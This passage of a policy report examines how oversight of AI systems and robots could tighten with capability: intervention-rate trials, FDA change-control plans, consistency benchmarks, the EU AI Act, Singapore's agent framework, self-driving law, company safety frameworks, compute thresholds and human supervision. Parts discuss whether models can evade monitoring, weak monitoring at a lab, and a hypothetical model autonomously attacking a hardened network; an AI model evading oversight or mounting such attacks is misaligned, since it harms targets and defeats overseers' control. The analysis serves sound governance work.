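A robot with twice the permitted rate would therefore pass about 41% of the time. If the operator could restart the trial after each failure, the robot would pass at least once in three attempts about 79% of the time. A robot exactly at the permitted rate, which should pass, would fail about one trial in four. If the operator used the same 400-hour window to decide on demotions, some acceptable robots would lose a level by chance.

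How much this matters depends on what an intervention usually involves. A care home might reasonably accept the 41% if staff mostly free a tray caught on a door, but it should not if they mostly pull the robot away from residents.

If meal rounds take four hours a day, a 400-hour trial lasts about three months and a 1,200-hour trial lasts ten. Ten robots running identical software could collect 1,200 hours in a month, but a grant covers a single robot. Pooling their records would give better statistics, provided that the robots and sites were similar enough. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, points out that testing software agents reliably across thousands of tasks would also take immense effort. It proposes building the most rigorous tests only when simpler research tests suggest that a product is nearly ready for the market.

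Wybe Labs acknowledges that nobody has validated its thresholds empirically. It hopes to calibrate them with data from ROBOWELL, a Nordic research programme on robots in residential care that runs until 2029. Those data could show which intervention rates are achievable and which lead to injuries, but they would not make a 400-hour trial any more informative about a single robot.

### Approval for changes that have not happened yet

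A record of operation describes the software that produced it. If a manufacturer retrains a robot's model in the ninth month of a ten-month trial, most of the recorded hours come from the old version. Restarting the trial after every update would discourage improvements, including safety fixes.

Medical regulators already face this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Significant changes normally require a new submission. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the "predetermined change control plan", which Congress put into law in December 2022. With such a plan, a manufacturer can get certain future changes approved along with the device.

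Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the manufacturer files a list of the specific changes it intends to make and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It also describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users, and it sets in advance the scores that a new version must reach. The FDA's 2025 version of the guidance keeps this structure.

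The manufacturer can afterwards make the listed changes without further review, as long as it follows the plan exactly. The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

| Software | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms while detection stays within an agreed margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
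| Skin-lesion analysis for primary-care staff | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet the minimum specification | Using thermal cameras, or offering a version directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The arrangement is strict. In the ventilator case, the manufacturer makes a change the FDA has approved but cannot carry out the agreed check, so it has to file again. Selling the device after departing from the plan would generally be illegal, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction.

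A plan must also keep the device within its intended use. The skin-lesion software may get better at analysing images for a clinician, but it may not start advising patients without one. The plan lets capability improve while permitted autonomy stays roughly the same, so it complements earned autonomy but doesn't replace it. A robot maker could use a change plan for routine retraining and still need a new period of supervised work before the robot acted with less supervision.

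The FDA has no equivalent of the automatic drop, but it asks manufacturers how they will monitor an updated device, what they will do if it performs worse than expected, and whether they have criteria for returning it to an earlier version. Returning software to a version that worked is often a better remedy than reducing its autonomy, since the fault may lie in the update.

At least one manufacturer has used a plan to replace the model in a diagnostic product, *Fibresolve*, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (detecting the disease when it is present) and specificity (ruling it out when it is absent). The developers also had to show that the update was no worse than the original for subgroups of patients, and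 to keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and testing sets.

Most manufacturers have not adopted predetermined change control plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 such devices the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, had one. The FDA finalised its guidance only that December, which might explain the low share, but Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports a later research letter that also found most manufacturers did not use the plans. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it files. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, which discusses a proposal to add the same mechanism to EU device law, notes that developers of innovative systems often cannot foresee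 such changes.

### High scores and consistent performance

Change plans and operating records both rely on measured performance, and most measurements are averages. A system can have an excellent average and still be unable to repeat a simple task reliably.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in 18 language models. They used 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

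On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, but they got all 16 answers right for only 86% of families on average. When all 16 answers had to be right, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. The gap between the two models grew from less than 7 percentage points to 29.

If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, these scores would be lower still, at about 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 23% for Claude Opus 5.5. The actual scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall, averaged across models, to questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half to questions it sometimes got right.

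This clustering undermines the assumption behind the 400-hour calculation. Suppose a robot always fails to detect a walking stick lying on the floor. It could complete 1,200 hours without an error if no resident dropped one, then fail the first time someone did. More hours in the same tidy corridor would add little evidence, so supervisors also need to test the robot in situations that are rare at the site. To catch intermittent errors, they need to repeat the same situation many times.

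Small changes to a task can also make a model fail. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family of four similar questions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. A regulator who tested one version of a task could easily miss the one the model gets wrong. Models from different companies also shared some of these weaknesses. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. An organisation that uses one model to check another should therefore not assume that their errors are independent.

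About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which is a concern for robots. More reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. Switching from low to high reasoning effort raised the consistency score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong during development, and they tested single answers instead of long tasks or physical robots. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, but nobody tested whether they would do so repeatedly. The size of the gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly still matters for oversight, since an autonomous system repeats its tasks all day.

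### Certification against a public failure rate

Wybe Labs set its own limit of 0.25 interventions. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that a public authority should decide how often a system may fail, because no engineering test can determine how much risk people ought to accept. It compares this to setting a speed limit, which implicitly allows some accidents in exchange for mobility. Developers would then have to show that their system stays within the published rate.

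Their main example is a car's emergency brake, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. The procedure has four steps:

1. The authority publishes the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions it covers, such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise.
2. The developer takes images that the network classifies correctly and makes many altered copies of each, within those conditions. For every copy it records how confident the network is in its strongest wrong answer.
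3. If these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), sometimes after a mathematical transformation, the developer uses the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake.
4. The developer averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the resulting upper bound is no higher than the published rate.

The procedure requires no access to the network's inner workings, so an outside body can repeat it. After a material update, that body tests the new version against the same rate and conditions, and the system loses its certificate if it fails. This certificate is easier to withdraw than one based on paperwork about how a company manages risk, because a new test can show that the system doesn't meet the certified rate.

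The evidence so far is limited. The method's estimates were less than 1% off on networks of about 300 neurons, where researchers could calculate the exact answer. The braking example contains no measurements from a real car. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption often fails for language models when the alterations are typing errors, and that random sampling can miss a narrow set of inputs on which the system fails badly.

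A more basic difficulty with their example is the number of images it would require. They borrow a limit from aviation of one failure per billion operating hours and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. By the author's own calculation, a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a computer checking a million images a second about 73,000 years. The authority would also have to convert a rate per hour into a rate per image. With a limit of one failure in 100 images, the minimum falls to about 23,000 images, which is practical. The method could therefore support certificates for tasks where occasional failures are tolerable, but an emergency brake would need other evidence, such as redundant sensors and records from the road.

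A certificate also covers only the conditions that the authority listed. Levy and Perl propose a monitor in the car that detects any other condition, such as heavy snow, and triggers a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe state. The car would then lose its autonomy within seconds, without anyone first reviewing its record.

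## Which laws and company policies already tighten with capability?

Wybe Labs' grants and Levy and Perl's certificates are still proposals, but several governments and the leading AI companies already apply stricter rules to some systems than to others. Which rules apply can depend on the job a system is meant to do, how independently it works, what it does in tests, or how much computing power its developer used to train it.

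| Regime | What brings stricter duties | Kind of trigger | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for AI systems | The use the provider intends | Use | Binding, though a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Capability, with computing power standing in for it | Binding |
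| Singapore's framework for AI agents | The use, the agent's tools and its freedom to decide | Use and permitted autonomy | Voluntary |
| Driving rules in the UK, the UN system and China | Approval of a car to drive itself in stated conditions | Autonomy, after a safety assessment | Binding, at different stages of adoption |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Capability | Written by the companies; California requires the largest to follow their own |
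| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Computing power and company size | Binding |

### The EU's two sets of tiers

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by the use their providers intend. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many machines and medical devices. It also counts as high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control. Chatbots and deepfake tools must meet disclosure requirements, and most other systems face few requirements or none.

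Technical ability has almost no effect on whether a system is classed as high-risk. A simple statistical program that scores loan applicants is high-risk, while a far more capable agent that writes software may not be. The research leader's correspondence agent would probably stay off the list as long as it only handled her letters. If her institute used the same agent to rank job applicants, that would be a hiring use, even though the agent's abilities had not changed. Under Article 25, the institute would then take on the provider's duties because it had changed the system's purpose.

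In limited cases, the EU AI Act does take into account how much a system decides. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk tier if it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment, unless it profiles individuals. A program that sorts job applications by date could qualify for this exemption, but one that scores the applicants could not.

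Autonomy comes in again through Article 14, on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of their own tendency to over-trust it
- interpret its output correctly
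- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Under the Act, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in policing and border control. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also give their overseers suitable training and authority. These rules are based on the assumption that trained people with a stop button can provide this oversight.

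Under Article 14, a more autonomous hiring program needs stronger oversight than a less autonomous one, even though both belong to the same tier. The provider has to work out how much stronger that oversight should be.

The Act's tier for general-purpose models with systemic risk is the part that refers directly to capability. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises automatically as the best models improve. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it meets the standard.

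A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the computing-power threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Developers in this tier must test their models, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

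### Singapore's limits on tools and decisions

Singapore has guidance written specifically for AI agents. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the current text, version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The legal publisher Conventus Law notes that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

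The framework separates an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it can decide what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. A programming agent that can search and read any file but cannot change one has a small action-space and high autonomy. One that can also edit files and browse the web, but needs approval at each step, has a large action-space and low autonomy.

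IMDA gives "capabilities" as another name for action-space. In this report's terms, action-space is closer to permission, because an organisation can shrink it by removing a tool without making the underlying model less able. IMDA's "capabilities" and ExxonMobil's capability grades therefore describe different things.

To decide whether an agent suits a job, the organisation considers how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Severity depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions. An agent can reschedule a meeting it booked by mistake, but it cannot take back a message sent to an outsider. Likelihood rises with autonomy, task complexity and exposure to untrusted material such as web pages. Access to external systems raises both severity and likelihood, because the agent could leak data to those systems and an attacker could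 use them to manipulate it.

IMDA recommends building limits into the software wherever possible. If an agent should not delete records, its operator should withhold the deletion tool instead of telling the agent not to use it, since a model can fail to follow an instruction. Employees generally should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

People then approve actions at significant checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible steps such as making payments or permanently deleting data, and unusual behaviour such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as approval for purchases above a set amount. If the supervisor can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

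One of the framework's company examples is Dayos, a Singapore firm that automates office work and uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step.

| Dayos tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, requests for access | Resolve the request once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
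| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between programs, accounting updates | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Releasing software to live systems, security changes | Nothing |

Access requests don't seem to belong in Tier 1. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but someone may already have read a confidential file. The person who confirms the agent's proposal may also be the one who wants the access, and an audit days later would find the error only after the harm was done.

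Dayos plans to reconsider Tier 3 as safeguards improve and are proven in real use, but it gives no date or required level of evidence, so this is not yet an adaptive rule. The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, with light review at the bottom and escalation to its technical architects at the top. Its condition is more definite than Dayos's, because it will not enable the higher levels until it has software that enforces its policies while the agents run.

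Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, has different permission rules for different actions. It can read files without approval. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, while permission to run a type of command can last for the whole project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the developer still has to approve it.

IMDA's framework does not tighten automatically when a better model comes out. If a company replaced an agent's model with a much more capable one but kept the same tools, instructions and checkpoints, most of IMDA's risk factors would stay the same. The company would have to detect the difference by following IMDA's advice to test agents and review significant changes. The framework is much more sensitive to new tools. For example, a tool that operates a computer by clicking and typing, as a person does, greatly increases what an agent can reach,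 even if its model is old.

### From driver to company on the road

A car may drive itself on the motorway and hand control back to the driver at the exit. Driving law therefore has to specify who is responsible at each point in the journey.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it is designed to travel with nobody watching the road and can do so safely and legally. The second requirement concerns how well the car drives, which the SAE levels leave out. The Act sets the aim that authorised cars be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

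For every authorised car, a company called the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how the car drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat, or "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding. That person keeps other duties, including insurance, and must take over when the car issues a request with enough warning. The immunity ends when the time to take over runs out, even if the person has fallen asleep. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on the duties a driver would have had.

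The regulator can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and the Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could lead drivers to think it drives itself. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services available earlier. Until the main provisions take effect, a person who switches on driver assistance in a private car in Britain is still legally the driver.

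UN regulations set out what a manufacturer must build into a car before selling it in the many countries that apply them. Under Regulation No. 171, for driver assistance, the driver remains responsible and the car must check that the driver is paying attention. Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping, allows the car to do the driving within set conditions. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a stop, beginning at least ten seconds after the request. It must also record when the system was on, which helps investigators establish who was driving.

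Regulation No. 157 at first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The countries involved approved the increase in a new vote, not under a schedule in the original rule. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general. It would require manufacturers to justify their safety claims and report on cars already in use. The working party sent the draft to its parent forum for a vote planned for June.

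Unlike these regulations, China's rules decide who pays after a crash, though they shift the burden less directly than Britain's. In a national pilot that four ministries launched in November 2023, each car has a "user entity", such as a fleet operator. If the car causes damage while driving itself, the user entity pays any damages the car's side owes beyond what insurance covers, and may then recover the money from a manufacturer or software developer that was at fault. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations hold the driver liable, or the owner or manager if there is no driver. Whoever is held liable can also pursue the manufacturer over a defect.

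The Chinese arrangement lets an injured pedestrian claim from someone local and leaves companies to dispute whether the software was defective. Its weakness is that a private driver in Shenzhen may have to start that dispute alone. Permission is also limited to particular roads and speeds. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two Level 3 models, one for traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for certain roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

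Autonomy is a workable trigger for tighter rules on cars because it is fairly clear when the driver hands over control, and a recorder can show whether the system was engaged. Nobody could identify the equivalent moment for the hospital program that doctors gradually stopped overriding.

### Company thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The largest AI developers have adopted safety frameworks that depend on what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training create and use biological weapons. They then test their models for signs of these abilities and use the results in decisions about development and release.

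Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each revise their frameworks from time to time. The editions below differ in what the company must do after a dangerous result.

| Framework | Main dangers covered | What follows when a model reaches a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3 (February 2026) | Weapons, automated AI research, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Regular risk reports argue that the remaining risk is acceptable; Anthropic commits to some safeguards alone and recommends stronger ones for the whole industry |
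| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3 (September 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, loss of human control | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and a review of the safety case before release |

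OpenAI's framework comes closest to a tier system with fixed thresholds. The third version of Anthropic's framework depends more on an overall argument about risk, which makes it more flexible but harder for outsiders to check. Earlier versions tied named sets of safeguards to named capability levels. That approach was already proving difficult in February 2026, when Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, supported Anthropic's decision to release that model under its third level of safeguards but thought the process for assigning levels was breaking down.

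#### One threshold from test to safeguard

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches "Critical" if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model can meet the lower standard, "High", by removing existing obstacles to large-scale attacks.

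Suppose an outside tester wants to know whether a new model meets the second definition. The tester builds a cyber range, a simulated target network that represents a company with hardened defences. Nobody has planted a way in, but the model breaks in without human help in every run.

This hypothetical result would fit the second definition well, because the model worked alone against a hardened target and had to find its own methods. But if no defenders were active on the network, the result would not show that the model could beat a company that was actively defending itself. And if the tester gave the model some initial access, the attack would not quite run from start to finish.

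Under OpenAI's April 2025 text, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards against misuse before release and security controls against theft. At "Critical", OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the higher standard. If the tester had switched off the model's safeguards to measure its full ability, the result would show that the model had crossed the threshold, but not whether the safeguards would stop a real attacker. Checking that would take a second test, in which skilled people try to get the model to produce the same attacks with its safeguards on.

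The same framework also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements for a reason other than capability. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own, as long as it announces the change and judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. The rule reflects how little one company's restraint achieves if others show none, but it also means the least careful developer can influence everyone's safeguards.

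#### An outside review of Anthropic's judgement

A company that writes, applies and interprets its own thresholds has an interest in the outcome. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provided one outside check in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report.

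METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

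This kind of agreement is awkward for a framework based on capability, which is meant to keep risk low by strengthening safeguards as models become more capable. If the risk is low mostly because models cannot yet do enough damage, the same safeguards would be much less reassuring after the next large improvement.

### Computing power as a trigger

Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone has built and tested it, which makes it hard for legislators to write a rule about capability. Computing power is easier to measure. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training data before training starts, so it can estimate the total computing power needed and update the figure during training. An inspector can compare the estimate with the number of chips and the hours they ran.

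For a standard language model, a common approximation of the operations in the main stage of training is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's figure and below California's.

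California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Developers of frontier models must publish information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These companies still choose their own thresholds, but following them is now partly a legal duty rather than purely voluntary.

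The bill became narrower as it moved through the legislature. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed independent audits planned from 2030 and excluded models below the computing threshold. They also removed a provision, described in an earlier Assembly analysis, that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer to keep up with technology. The law requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions each year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

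*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check the companies' claims. In their view, it mainly produces evidence for writing better laws later. They also expect the choice of which companies to cover to help shape the law's effects for years.

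#### Why the figure is losing its meaning

That choice became harder on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that some took considerably less, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A law written for the world's most capable models therefore does not treat most of one leading company's recent models as frontier models.

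Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the word "most" in the statement leaves open whether Anthropic's largest models used more. A company with even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer under SB 53, so Anthropic could still have to publish a safety framework. The duties that apply to each frontier model would not apply to its smaller models.

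The main reason for the change is that developers now get more out of each operation. Some of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving feedback. Pretraining itself teaches a model to predict text, and its error in doing so is called "loss". Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's article on models whose loss was nearly the same:

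| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly identical for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly identical for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly identical for all three | 140 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. The models ran under different test configurations, which could explain a small gap, but only a large distortion would produce a 12-point difference.

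Evidence from outside Anthropic supports this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years it examined as in the previous two. The acceleration roughly coincided with the turn to reinforcement learning. But more training does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Grok 4, which was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

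SB 53's definition already counts the operations used in reinforcement learning. Its fixed number of operations is a problem because the same number produces more capability each year.

According to IT之家, McCandlish said Anthropic had regarded the 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. He said the higher threshold had left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

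A tenfold cut to a compute threshold would soon be out of date. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years). At a threefold rate, the same drop would take about 25 months. Legislators could easily spend that long debating an ordinary amendment to set a new figure.

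Efficiency also weakens plans that depend on watching large data centres. backslashN worries that international agreements assume dangerous models will need computing clusters large enough to monitor. If trailing developers can reach the same abilities with much less computing power, a monitor who counts chips will miss them. The text of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anticipates part of this problem with a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

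#### What could replace it

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and hold back at each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit based only on loss would miss everything that happens in reinforcement learning, which SB 53's count of operations includes. A company that reached the limit could do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan warns might make models harder to align.

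Loss can also overstate gains in capability. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that since the start of 2026 OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in measured capability. A rule based on loss alone might have tightened far more than the models' abilities justified.

Anthropic would combine several measures, including what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI does. These measures are closer to what regulators care about, but they are harder to put on a scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say that one improvement was twice as large as another. This is a serious objection to a rule triggered by a ten-point rise on an index, but it has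 less force against a threshold such as breaking into a hardened network, where the tester only needs to know whether the model succeeded.

Tests for specific abilities usually come late. A developer can run them on partly trained models, but if it discovers a dangerous ability in the final month, it already holds a model that could be stolen. Computing power is still useful for deciding early which developers must test, and the test results can then determine which safeguards they need. The EU's rule for general-purpose models roughly follows this division, because a computing threshold brings models to the Commission's attention and the Commission can still designate a model that falls below it. SB 53 has no equivalent power of designation.

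California may add more direct controls. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations for standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Under another recommendation, the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. That cap would require officials to measure how much of a company's research its models carry out.

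Anthropic has begun to publish such a measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people and software oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Checking these figures is harder than counting operations. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had extensive access to the company and could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A regulator using these measures as a trigger would need a legal right to the evidence and staff who could interpret it.

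## Can people still supervise systems as they become more capable?

ExxonMobil's supervised agents, Dayos's second tier and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act all depend on a person noticing when a machine is about to make a mistake. A human check makes a system safer only if the person catches errors that would otherwise go through, without blocking much of the system's good work.

A more capable system usually makes fewer errors, which gives the person checking it less reason to look. If checking an action takes two minutes and one action in 100 is wrong, a reviewer works for a little over three hours for each error there is to find. If one in 1,000 is wrong, that rises to 33 hours. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested ways of helping people judge AI output and found it hard to help them when they knew the system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

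### What a supervisor needs

A nurse who approves each lift by a care robot needs the information, ability and authority that Baum and Laux require, and also time to think before the lift begins. As part of that ability, she has to know the robot's weaknesses well enough to recognise a bad plan.

She also needs a reason to pay attention, such as knowing that somebody checks her approvals or seeing errors often enough to expect another. If the previous 500 lifts went well, looking carefully at the next one takes effort and seems to achieve nothing.

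These conditions can change during a working day. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. Practitioners understood what they could observe, such as changed files, but were less sure what data the agent had used or why it had made a decision. How closely they checked a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and how rushed they were.

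### Meaningful human control

The same problem arose earlier in the debate over autonomous weapons. Militaries could say that an operator was part of every attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this standard too loose, because the operator might have incomplete information, very little time and a display that favoured one answer. They therefore asked for "meaningful" human control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

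The first is "tracking", which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts that matter for them, so its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts were different. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It made no mistakes on new pictures, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. So a good record does not prove that a system tracks the right thing.

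A system may also respond to immediate reasons but miss broader ones. Baum and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that slows, merges and gives way correctly but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes the original requirement that a system's actions be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on some person's part. A hospital could not meet this condition by naming a supervisor who does not know when the software fails.

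The relevant reasons can come from designers or legislators as well as from the person using the system, so a car that will not exceed the speed limit may be under meaningful human control even when its driver is late. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also point out that a system can meet their conditions and still pursue bad goals.

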